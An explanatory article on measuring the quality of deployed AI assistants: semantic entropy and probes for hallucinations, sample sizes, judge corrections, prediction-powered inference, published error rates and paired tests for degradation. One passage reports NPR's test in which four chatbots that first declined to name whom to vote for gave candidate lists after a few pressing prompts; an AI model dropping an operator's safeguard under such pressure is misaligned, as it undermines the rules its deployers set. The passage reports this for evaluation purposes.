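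The method first samples several answers, ten in their main experiments. It then groups them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, as judged by a language model. "You have two weeks" and "The limit is 14 days" therefore count as one answer despite sharing no important words. If nⱼ of the M answers fall into group j, the simplest version of semantic entropy is

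SE = −Σⱼ (nⱼ/M) · ln(nⱼ/M).

Suppose the shop asks its assistant ten times how long the customer has to return the opened headphones. Six answers say 14 days, three say 30 days and one says that she can't return opened goods at all. The entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning give −1 · ln 1 = 0, and ten different meanings give ln 10, or 2.30. The shop could send questions with high entropy to a member of staff. The score describes the question and doesn't identify the right answer. In this example most of the answers are correct.

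When a reply contains several statements, Farquhar and colleagues first split it into separate claims, have a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sample new answers to those questions. Each claim gets its own score, so the method could flag the return period in the headphones reply without flagging the postage.

Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. The AUC here is the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a correct one. Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong, for instance by treating "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers. The experiments used models from 2023 and withheld the source passages, because the models made too few mistakes when given them. The results therefore don't establish that the method works for an assistant that is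 given the policy.

Stored replies also defeat the method, because ten copies of one answer always give an entropy of 0.

### Errors that repeat

If the assistant misreads section 3 the same way every time, it answers 30 days all ten times and the entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers. The entropy depends only on how the answers are distributed over groups, not on whether the largest group is right. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not detect systematic errors.

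Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong greedy answer. On two sets of questions and four models, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low AUC for self-consistent errors follows largely from the definition, since errors that don't vary must have an entropy near zero. More importantly, larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so the share of errors that sampling can't detect grew with model size.

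A second model can help, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A second model would help less if the error came from a confusing sentence in the policy, which could mislead both models.

Tests on more recent models confirm that repeated errors are common. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY used seven sets of questions that included financial texts and handwritten cheques. Depending on the set, all the samples fell into one group for between 39% and 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations. On GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.62.

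Part of this failure seems to come from how the answers were grouped. Pawar and colleagues merged answers whose numerical representations were similar enough, which can put two different amounts into one group. On the cheques, standard semantic entropy scored 0.50, but a variant that kept the degree of similarity between answers scored 0.77 on the same samples. The samples therefore differed in informative ways that the merging cutoff had hidden.

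### What newer detectors achieve

The cheapest alternative is to ask the model how confident it is. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets and four open-weight models. Stated confidence had an AUC between 0.50 and 0.69, depending on the task and model, so the stated confidence of 0.95 for the headphones reply is weak evidence. Token probabilities were often more useful. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested a score based on the token probabilities of a single reply. Across eight sets of questions and ten models, it did about as well as methods that need many samples. The score requires an API that returns token probabilities.

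Probes usually do better. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise errors from a model's activations, using examples labelled by people or other models. The table compares methods based on agreement between samples against alternatives tested on the same data.

| Study | Task | Agreement between samples | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Question answering | Semantic entropy: 0.59–0.66 | Trained probe: 0.74–0.81 |
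| Li and colleagues | Answers from supplied documents | Semantic entropy: 0.51–0.61 | Trained probe: 0.70–0.78 |
| Pawar and colleagues | Seven tasks, GPT-5.4 | Semantic entropy: 0.48–0.62 | Best method for each task: 0.67–0.81 |

The gap is similar for long answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), the best probes reached 0.90 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, and 0.93 on Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.68.

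A much simpler method sometimes appears to do better. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) reports scores of 0.836 for plain word overlap between samples from a small Llama model and 0.691 for semantic entropy. But the model answered only 12 of 200 questions correctly, so the ranking is very uncertain. Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. Belikova and Rykov show that the same prediction can score anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the test marks errors by character, word, name or sentence.

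The shop can compare a reply with the policy, which gives it an advantage over an operator whose model answers from memory. In *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026), checking whether the source implies the answer detected hallucinations with an AUC of 0.767, compared with 0.725 for agreement between samples and 0.610 for token probabilities. A formula that combined such signals reached 0.793, hardly more than the 0.787 from averaging them.

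Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, make this comparison with a probe that also works on replies from closed models. A separate open-weight model reads the source, the question and the finished reply. The method averages that model's activations over the reply, and a classifier trained on 15,090 human-labelled replies converts the average into a probability that something in the reply lacks support. On 2,700 test replies from six models, the AUC was 0.879 to 0.894, depending on which of four models read them. Asking the same four models whether the reply contained anything unsupported gave an AUC of 0.42 to 0.73. Averaging the probe's score with that of a detector that marks unsupported passages raised the AUC to 0.924, and the check took a fraction of a second.

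The probe performs worse when errors are rare. About 35% of test replies overall contained unsupported statements. For the two models with a rate near 10%, F1 at the standard cutoff was about 0.40, so missed errors and false alarms together outnumbered caught errors by about three to one. An operator with a fairly reliable assistant would have to choose the cutoff using its own labelled replies. The probe also checks only whether statements are supported, so it might flag the true refund time in the headphones reply and would accept a false statement copied from an outdated policy.

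### Ratings, edits and retries

User feedback provides evidence about quality without extra work by reviewers, but each kind measures something slightly different. A thumbs up shows that a user was satisfied at that moment and chose to say so. The headphones customer would probably give one, because she got the reply she hoped for. She will learn about the 14-day limit when the shop rejects her parcel, and if she then complains by phone, staff may not connect her complaint with the chat. Kleinkop and colleagues used completed human annotations in their experiments, and they note that real user feedback is sparser and noisier and arrives later.

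People who leave ratings are also rarely typical of everyone who received a reply. Suppose 900 of a shop's 1,000 customers are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied customers and 10% of the others leave a rating, the shop gets 9 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down. Its approval rate is 47%, although 90% of its customers were satisfied.

When staff correct drafts before sending them, their edits are evidence of the drafts' quality. A common measure counts the characters added, removed or replaced, but the size of an edit is a poor guide to how serious the error was. Changing "30" to "14" replaces only two characters and corrects the worst mistake in the headphones reply, whereas a friendlier greeting might add fifty. A draft sent unchanged may have been good, or the employee may not have checked it against the policy.

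A retry, in which the user asks for another reply or rephrases the question, often means that the first attempt failed. It can also mean that the connection dropped or that the user wanted a second version to choose from. Some failures don't lead to a retry, because the user gives up or believes the wrong answer.

All three signals leave out people who are affected by an output but never see it in the product, such as a patient whose doctor receives a machine-written summary. When a program consumes the output, there are no signals at all. Feedback is therefore better for finding replies to review than for measuring quality. The shop could send a reviewer every thumbs down, heavily edited draft and repeated question, along with a random sample of conversations that drew no reaction. It would be most likely to find the headphones reply in the random sample.

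## Estimating how often a deployed system gives bad outputs

An operator that can judge one reply still needs to know how common bad replies are. The error rate p is the share of all outputs in a period that fail the requirements. If the shop's assistant sends 100,000 replies in a month and 5,000 are bad, p is 5%. Nobody will read all 100,000, so the operator has to estimate p from a sample, an automatic judge that makes mistakes, or both.

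The rate also depends on whether the unit is a reply or a conversation. Suppose every conversation has five replies, and one conversation in five contains a single bad reply. Then the rate is 4% per reply and 20% per conversation.

### Drawing the sample

In a simple random sample, every output has the same chance of selection. The operator lists the month's replies, has a computer pick some at random and has people score them. The share of bad replies in the sample will be a little too high or too low, but right on average. An operator that samples only English conversations, or only customers who agreed to share their data, learns the rate only for that group.

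Complaints and user ratings don't show how often a system gives bad outputs, because the people who respond aren't typical of everyone who received a reply. Flagged cases don't show this either, because someone picked them out for looking bad, but they can help to compare two models. According to Peters's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on difficult conversations flagged for factual errors. That reduction could mean the error rate fell from 50% to 31% or from 1% to 0.6%.

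Comparisons on flagged cases can also make the newer model look better than it is. Suppose a model makes a certain mistake in 60% of attempts, and users flag conversations where it happens. The model made the mistake in all of the flagged conversations, but if it answered the same questions again, it would make the mistake in only 60% of them and would seem to have improved. A fair comparison therefore needs new answers to the flagged questions from both models.

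An operator that knows where errors are likely can do better than a simple random sample. In stratified sampling, it divides the traffic into groups (strata), samples each one separately, and weights the results by each group's share of the traffic, Wₕ:

p̂ = Σₕ Wₕ·p̂ₕ, with variance Σₕ Wₕ²·pₕ(1 − pₕ)/nₕ

Suppose 90% of the shop's questions are routine and get bad replies 2% of the time, while the other 10% are about returning opened goods and get bad replies 32% of the time. The overall rate of bad replies is then 5%. A simple random sample of 1,000 replies estimates this rate with a standard error of 0.69 percentage points. If reviewers instead score 730 routine replies and 270 about opened goods, the standard error falls to 0.55 points. A simple random sample would need about 1,590 reviews to match that. The best split makes each nₕ proportional to Wₕ·√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), so it gives more reviews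 to large groups and to groups whose rate of bad replies is closer to 50%.

In those 1,000 reviews, the operator would find about 15 bad routine replies and 86 bad replies about opened goods. If it forgot to apply the weights, it would report 101 out of 1,000, twice the true rate.

### How many outputs to review

For a simple random sample of n outputs, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for n gives the number of reviews needed for a margin e:

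n = 1.96²·p(1 − p)/e²

To estimate an error rate of 5% to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, the operator needs 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95/0.01², or about 1,825 reviews. At three minutes each, these take about 91 hours. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many reviews. The amount of traffic hardly matters, so 1,825 reviews are enough whether the service produces a hundred thousand outputs or ten million.

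The formula assumes that the outputs are independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that those of a deployed model are not, because users react to earlier replies and each exchange becomes context for the next. An assistant that misreads a question at the start of a conversation will often repeat the mistake. If reviewers score whole conversations of m replies, and r is the correlation between verdicts within a conversation, the variance grows by a factor of

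1 + (m − 1)·r.

With five replies per conversation and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3. The 1,825 reviews then give the same precision as about 608 independent ones, and the margin of error is 1.7 percentage points instead of 1. The operator can avoid this by drawing replies individually from the whole month, so that few come from the same conversation.

For rare failures the margin formula breaks down. If reviewers find no failures, the estimate is 0% and so is the calculated margin, which would mean that the operator is certain. A better approach is to look for the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures in n outputs:

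(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if reviewers find no failures in a random sample of n outputs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 reviews without a failure, the rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would be 30,000 failures a day for a service that produces ten million outputs daily. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 100,000, reviewers would have to read 300,000 outputs and find no failures. A single failure among 1,000 reviews raises the upper limit from 0.3% to about 0.47%.

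These limits also assume that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only 80%, the limit after 1,000 clean reviews is 3/800, or about 0.38%. For failures this rare, human review of a random sample is impractical, so operators use automatic judges.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A judge's sensitivity, Se, is the share of bad outputs that it flags. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of good outputs that it passes. The share q of all outputs that it flags combines correct flags with false ones:

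q = Se·p + (1 − Sp)·(1 − p)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the solution for p in 1978, for medical screening tests. With a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 95% and flags on 8% of outputs, it gives

p = (q + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1) = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 4%.

In 10,000 outputs, 400 are bad and 9,600 are good. The judge flags 320 of the bad ones and 480 of the good ones, so only 40% of its 800 flags are right. A dashboard that showed the raw flag rate of 8% would show twice the real error rate of 4%, even though the judge missed 80 bad outputs.

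The correction is unreliable when errors are rare. If the operator measured the specificity on 200 good outputs, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. Across that range, the estimated error rate goes from 0% at a specificity of 92% to 7.7% at 98%. The operator would have to test the judge on about 3,000 good outputs to reduce the margin on the error rate to one point, even if it knew the sensitivity exactly. It could reach the same precision without a judge by having people score about 1,475 randomly chosen outputs.

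Sensitivity and specificity also have to be the same on current traffic as they were in the test. A judge that caught 80% of errors in March may catch fewer in June if the errors have become subtler. An impossible result is one sign that a figure is wrong. If this judge flagged only 4% of outputs, the formula would give an error rate of −1.3%, most likely because the specificity is now higher than 95%.

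### Prediction-powered inference

The operator can avoid relying on an old test by having people score a random sample of the same traffic that the judge is scoring. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced a general method for this in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. The judge gives a verdict J on each of N outputs, 1 for bad and 0 for good, and people give a verdict H on n of them. The estimate is the judge's average over all outputs plus the average difference between the human and the judge on the sample:

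p̂ = (1/N)·Σᵢ Jᵢ + (1/n)·Σⱼ (Hⱼ − Jⱼ)

Suppose the judge flags 8.0% of 100,000 replies. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 83 and people find 42 bad. The human rate minus the judge's rate in the sample is (42 − 83)/1,000, or −4.1 percentage points. Adding this to 8.0% gives an estimate of 3.9%. The human scores alone give 4.2%. The combined estimate is lower because the sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of flagged replies than the traffic as a whole.

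When N is much larger than n, the variance is approximately

Var(p̂) ≈ Var(J)/N + Var(H − J)/n.

With millions of outputs, the first term is close to zero, so the judge helps only if H − J has a lower variance than H. If 4% of outputs are errors, the variance of H is 0.04 × 0.96, or 0.0384. For a judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, H − J is 1 for the 0.8% of outputs that are missed errors, −1 for the 4.8% that are false alarms, and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.0544. Adding this judge therefore makes the estimate less precise than using human scores alone.

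A refinement called PPI++ solves this by multiplying the judge's verdicts by a weight λ, both in the overall average and in the differences. The best weight for a very large N is Cov(H, J)/Var(J), which is 0.39 here. The table shows how many outputs people must score to estimate a 4% error rate to within one percentage point.

| Method | Variance per scored output | Human scores needed |
|---|---|---|
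| Human scores alone | 0.0384 | 1,475 |
| Prediction-powered, judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity | 0.0544 | 2,090 |
| The same judge with a weight of 0.39 | 0.0271 | 1,040 |
| Prediction-powered, judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity | 0.0136 | 520 |

A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the sample measures the judge's average error and the formula removes it. The method assumes that the scored outputs are a random sample of the traffic, that the same version of the judge scored all of them, and that the human verdicts are correct. If reviewers overlook outdated policy statements, the estimate won't include them.

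Operators can also replace the reviewers with a stronger, more expensive judge. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, built a monitor in which a cheap judge scores every output for about $0.0002 each and a strong judge scores a sample for about $0.0016 each. Li then simulated a mild drop in quality in a single topic, which the cheap judge could not detect. A test that pooled all topics never detected the drop, even when the strong judge scored 30% of outputs. Separate tests for each topic detected it with the same amount of strong judging. This monitor costs about a third as much as running the strong judge on every output, but it measures quality by the strong judge's judgments, which may differ from people's.

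### Estimates without labels

Some methods estimate the error rate without human scores for the live traffic. The simplest averages the model's confidence. If the assistant's confidence over 10,000 replies averages 93%, the estimated error rate is 7%. This works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that replies with a confidence of 93% are right 93% of the time. Xie distinguishes confidence, a number computed from the model, from validity, which is whether that number means what it is supposed to mean in actual use.

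*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that needs only a ranking of outputs by confidence. Suppose people scored 1,000 replies before launch and found 100 wrong. The operator finds the confidence level that 100 of the 1,000 replies fall below, say 0.72. If 16% of live replies fall below 0.72, the estimated error rate is 16%. In the paper's experiments with classifiers, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

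They also proved that no such method can work in every case without assumptions about how the live data differ from the labelled data. For example, suppose the shop extends the return period for opened electronics from 14 days to 30, but nobody updates the document its assistant reads. Customers ask the same questions, and the assistant gives the same answers with the same confidence, but its answers about that return period are now wrong. A method without labels has the same data to work from before and after the change, so it must give the same error rate for both periods, and at least one of those estimates must be wrong.

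The operator can rule this case out by assuming, for example, that the mix of questions changes but the right answer to each question does not. The labelled replies then remain valid, and the operator can reweight them to match the new mix. Reweighting fails for kinds of question that the labelled set does not contain, such as those about a new product line. The operator can't check such assumptions from the unlabelled data alone. A rise in the share of low-confidence replies is a good reason to have people score a new sample, but it does not measure the error rate.

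### Error rates on ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI has published several rates of bad outputs based on real use of ChatGPT. For the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, it measured factual errors on production traffic with web browsing enabled.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Replies with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
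| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |

The ranking of models can depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per reply. o3 made a slightly smaller share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o, but more of its replies contained a major incorrect claim.

Later figures for GPT-5 Thinking are quite different. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 (its report on the model's tests and risks) found that 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were incorrect and 7.3% of its replies had at least one major error. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, 5.8% of replies had a major error. OpenAI used prompts designed to resemble real conversations and an AI grader with web access. Since the first measurement, GPT-5 Thinking's share of incorrect claims had fallen by three quarters, while its share of replies with a major error had risen by half. A change in the model is unlikely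 to explain both, so the prompts, the grader or the way of counting claims had probably changed. Such rates are useful for comparing models within one test, but not across tests.

The hallucination sections of OpenAI's newest system cards, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), report performance on cases that users had flagged. Those results can't give an error rate for ordinary use.

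OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates how often replies in ordinary traffic break OpenAI's content rules, but not how often they contain factual errors. Before the release, OpenAI took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the new replies automatically. The sample excluded users who had not allowed this use of their data and conversations that contained images or other media. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy and that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies.

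At rates this low, the automatic labeller must almost never flag a harmless reply. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would produce ten false alarms per 100,000 replies, which is more than the harassment forecast. OpenAI acknowledges that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. Even with perfect labels, sampling error means it would take about 1.1 million replies to estimate a rate of 8.6 per 100,000 to within a fifth of its value.

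OpenAI tested the simulation by applying it to GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with that model's actual traffic. The median discrepancy was a factor of 1.2, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might appear as 12. This is good evidence that rewritten replies resemble real ones, but the comparison wouldn't detect mistakes that the labeller makes on both.

### Journalists' scores for news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports one of the largest evaluations by human experts. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. In May and June 2025, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions about current news. Without knowing which assistant had written an answer, 271 journalists scored 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, the separation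 of opinion from fact, added opinion, and context. They judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and some problem in 81%. Sourcing was the most common cause, with significant problems in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20%. Project teams then checked every significant problem for evidence, which removes false alarms but does not find errors the journalists missed.

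The ranking of the assistants depends on which requirement is applied. Gemini did worst overall, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the others, mainly because 72% of its answers failed on sourcing. But on factual accuracy, Gemini had the fewest significant problems, in 94 of 675 answers (14%), and ChatGPT had the most, in 135 of 678 (20%). An operator that shows users the sources would therefore rank these assistants differently from one that uses only the facts.

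The 45% depends on the mix of assistants and questions tested, so it shouldn't be read as the share of all news answers that are seriously flawed. Each assistant counts equally, whatever its number of users. If 70% of questions went to ChatGPT and 10% to each of the others, the same results would give about 40%. The choice of questions matters even more: leaving out sourcing, the share of answers with significant problems ranged from 9% for the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup to 48% for whether Trump was starting a trade war. Treating the 2,709 answers as independent gives a margin of error of 1.9 points, but they all answer the same 30 questions, and a different 30 could have moved the result by more than that.

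The test conditions also differed from ordinary use. Broadcasters that normally block AI assistants from their sites lifted the blocks, and each prompt included a request to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible. That request may have caused some of the sourcing errors, because an assistant could cite the broadcaster for information it had found elsewhere.

In an earlier, similar test by the BBC, 51% of answers had significant problems, compared with 37% of the BBC's answers in the international study. Some of this improvement may be because the questions for the international study had to be chosen further in advance, so fewer were about fast-moving stories, on which assistants tend to do badly.

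### Voting questions and the disputed interface

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the research firm Dewey Digital tested seven chatbots and AI search services for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, using questions about 63 close races (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). The firm took the questions from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions, kept the exact wording, and had collected 151,872 answers by late October. These questions are closer to real traffic than questions written by experts, although people may ask a chatbot different things than they type into a search engine.

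Two other studies tested chatbots on election questions. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) used general voting prompts in English. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on news topics, including elections.

| Study | What counted as a bad answer | Share of answers |
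|---|---|---|
| Gardner, voting logistics | Could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline | 5.9% |
| Gardner, voting logistics | A stated fact is wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
| ISD | Wrong or outdated | 12% |
| ISD | Wrong, outdated, incomplete or unclear | 29% |
| Bloomberg Government, on Forum AI | At least one factual error | 36% |
| Bloomberg Government, on Forum AI | Fails on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

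The tests used different questions and chatbots, but much of the spread in their failure rates comes from how they defined failure. Within Forum AI's test, the broader definition raised the failure rate from 36% to 90%.

An average over seven services can also differ widely from the error rate of any one of them. On voting questions, Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Refusals complicate the comparison further, because a service that declines difficult questions can have a low error rate and still be of little use to voters. In the Spanish version of the test, 32% of voting questions produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. An operator should therefore report both how often its service gives wrong answers and how often it gives none.

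McQue (2026) covered the results for the US broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic disputed how the results applied to Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic's spokesperson said that part of the research had used the API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that its internal comparison had found the API and web answers comparable.

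Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because an error rate describes a whole system, including the harness. The Claude website adds standing instructions that a bare API request lacks, and Anthropic said it had recently changed those instructions to improve replies to requests for voting advice. But for a company that builds a voting guide on the API, the API's error rate is the relevant one if the test used the same settings and tools as the guide.

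Neither side has settled the question for people who use the website. In Anthropic's midterm test of more than 600 prompts, its models Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. Searching makes a current answer more likely, but the test did not measure whether the answers were right. In 2024, Proof News got three different answers from one Claude model, depending on whether it used the API or the chatbot. With so few answers, the differences could be ordinary randomness in the model's output.

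NPR's own experiment shows that chatbots' refusals to say whom to vote for can fail, but not how often they do. Its reporters posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but four gave lists of candidates after two or three prompts, and some of those prompts said the user was in a hurry. Anthropic said that requests for whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in a week of September. That figure measures only how often people ask. To estimate how many voters received such lists, we would also need to know what share of ordinary requests Claude answers with one.

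The dispute over the interface would be easy to resolve. Researchers could send the same randomly chosen questions through the API and the website on the same days, and have people score the answers without knowing which interface produced them. About 180 answers from each would give an 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of 33% from one of 20%.

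## Deciding whether quality has fallen after a change

An operator that replaces a model, edits a system prompt or learns of an update by its provider needs to know whether the outputs got worse. It can give both versions the same fixed set of tasks and compare the results task by task. If it instead estimates the error rates before and after from separate samples, one sample may contain harder requests than the other, which can hide a small change. Using the same tasks removes most of this random variation, but the operator loses that advantage if it compares only the two average scores.

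### Comparing two versions task by task

Suppose the shop asks its old assistant and a new version the same 1,000 stored customer questions, and scores each reply as right or wrong.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 450 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 450 |

The old version got 510 questions right and the new one 490, a drop of 2 percentage points. If the two scores came from separate sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(2 × 0.51 × 0.49/1,000), or 2.2 points. Two equally good versions would show a drop of 2 points or more about 19% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and researchers by convention call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%.

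That calculation is wrong here, because both versions answered the same questions. Kübler and colleagues use a test that takes this into account. Let b be the number of tasks that turn from right to wrong, c the number that turn from wrong to right, and d the number that both versions get right. Out of N tasks, the old version's accuracy is (b + d)/N and the new version's is (c + d)/N, so the drop is

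(b + d)/N − (c + d)/N = (b − c)/N.

The 450 questions that both versions got right cancel out, and the 450 that both got wrong never enter the formula. Only the 100 disagreements matter. If the versions are equally accurate, each disagreement is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The p-value is therefore the probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses:

p = Σₖ C(b + c, k) / 2ᵇ⁺ᶜ, summed from k = b to b + c.

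The probability of 60 or more heads in 100 tosses is 0.028, so the same 2-point drop is now significant. Kübler and colleagues call this method the exact one-sided McNemar test, after the statistician who described the problem in 1947. It is one-sided because it detects only declines. An operator who also wants to detect improvements has to double the p-value, here to 0.057, and so should choose between the one-sided and two-sided tests before seeing the results.

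The gain comes from a smaller standard error. If f is the share of tasks on which the versions disagree, the standard error for two equally good versions is √(f/N). With f at 10%, this is 1.0 point instead of 2.2. Kübler and colleagues give an accuracy of 50% and a disagreement rate of 10% as typical for compressed or sped-up models, so the example is realistic.

Even the paired test misses many real declines. Its power against a true drop of δ is approximately

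Φ(δ·√(N/f) − 1.645),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,000 tasks and 10% disagreement, the test detects a true drop of 2 points only 64% of the time. Raising the power to 80% takes about 1,550 tasks, and detecting a 1-point drop with the same power takes about 6,200. If the versions disagree on 20% of tasks instead of 10%, the power with 1,000 tasks falls to 41%. An operator therefore can't work out how many tasks it needs from the size of the drop alone. It also needs a rough idea of how often the versions will disagree.

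### Drops of less than one percentage point

Kübler and colleagues tried the test on altered and unaltered copies of several models. They used six public benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total, except for the 70B model, where they used five with 20,282. The table shows some of the results. Each p-value comes from a single test that pools all the benchmarks.

| Change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Drop in points | p |
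|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, same command run again | 163 | 168 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, different type of GPU | 327 | 363 | −0.14 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit model (FP8) | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 1.73 | below 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit cache | 453 | 395 | 0.29 | 0.025 |

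The 8-bit model and the 8-bit cache changed the score on almost the same number of questions (2,201 and 2,283), but only the cache made the model worse. A rule that flags any change affecting more than 5% of scores would have flagged both, while a rule that allows drops of less than 2 points would have passed both, as well as the 4-bit weights.

The smallest drop in the table is 58 questions out of 20,282. Treating the two scores as independent would give it a p-value of about 0.28. The abstract's claim that such drops of 0.3% can be "confidently" attributed to real degradation is a little too strong for this case. The researchers combined the benchmarks in three ways and counted a model as degraded if any of the three p-values fell below 5%. In theory this can raise the false alarm rate to 15%, although it stayed lower in their simulations. The three p-values for this model were 0.025, 0.046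 and 0.076, and the study made 17 such comparisons. The evidence for the drop of 0.79 points is far stronger.

The three ways of combining benchmarks suit different kinds of decline. Pooling all the questions works best when a change hurts every task a little. If it hurts only one task, the other tasks add noise, and a test based on the largest standardised drop works better. To allow for picking the worst of several results, that test simulates coin tosses for every task repeatedly and records the largest drop each time. Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the separate p-values, does reasonably well in both situations.

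The comparison can also reveal faults in the serving software. A 4-bit copy of the 70B model scored 18% instead of 57%. The drop was much smaller when Kübler and colleagues spot-checked the copy in another program, so they suspect a bug in vLLM.

### Leaving out tasks that never change

Since only disagreements count, the shop would have got the same p-value without the 900 questions on which its two versions agreed. It can't know in advance which questions those will be, but it can guess, and Kübler and colleagues recommend removing tasks on which the answer is unlikely to change between right and wrong.

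Llama 3.1 8B answered the 12,032 multiple-choice questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark ten times at a temperature of 0.3. It was either always right or always wrong on 5,604 of them. Removing those questions cut the set almost in half but kept 86% of the changes caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by an 8-bit cache.

A shortened set no longer measures accuracy, and it exaggerates any drop because the same net losses are divided by fewer tasks. It can also miss new kinds of fault that affect the tasks a model used to always get right. For example, a prompt edit might make the assistant answer in the wrong language. An operator should therefore keep some easy tasks, especially those where a failure would be serious.

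### Running the same task several times

Repeating each task averages out some of the randomness in a model's replies, but it doesn't add new tasks. Suppose 12 tasks change from right to wrong and 8 change from wrong to right, and the test gives a p-value of 0.25. If the operator runs everything ten times with greedy decoding and gets the same results each time, it has 120 changes for the worse and 80 for the better. Entering these counts into the test gives a p-value of about 0.003, although the repeats add no evidence about whether the new version is worse.

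Kübler and colleagues average each task's score over its repeats, then subtract the new version's average from the old version's. If the versions are equally good, each difference could just as well have had the opposite sign. The operator randomly flips the signs of these differences m times (say, 100,000) and counts how many times, k, the average drop is at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is (k + 1)/(m + 1).

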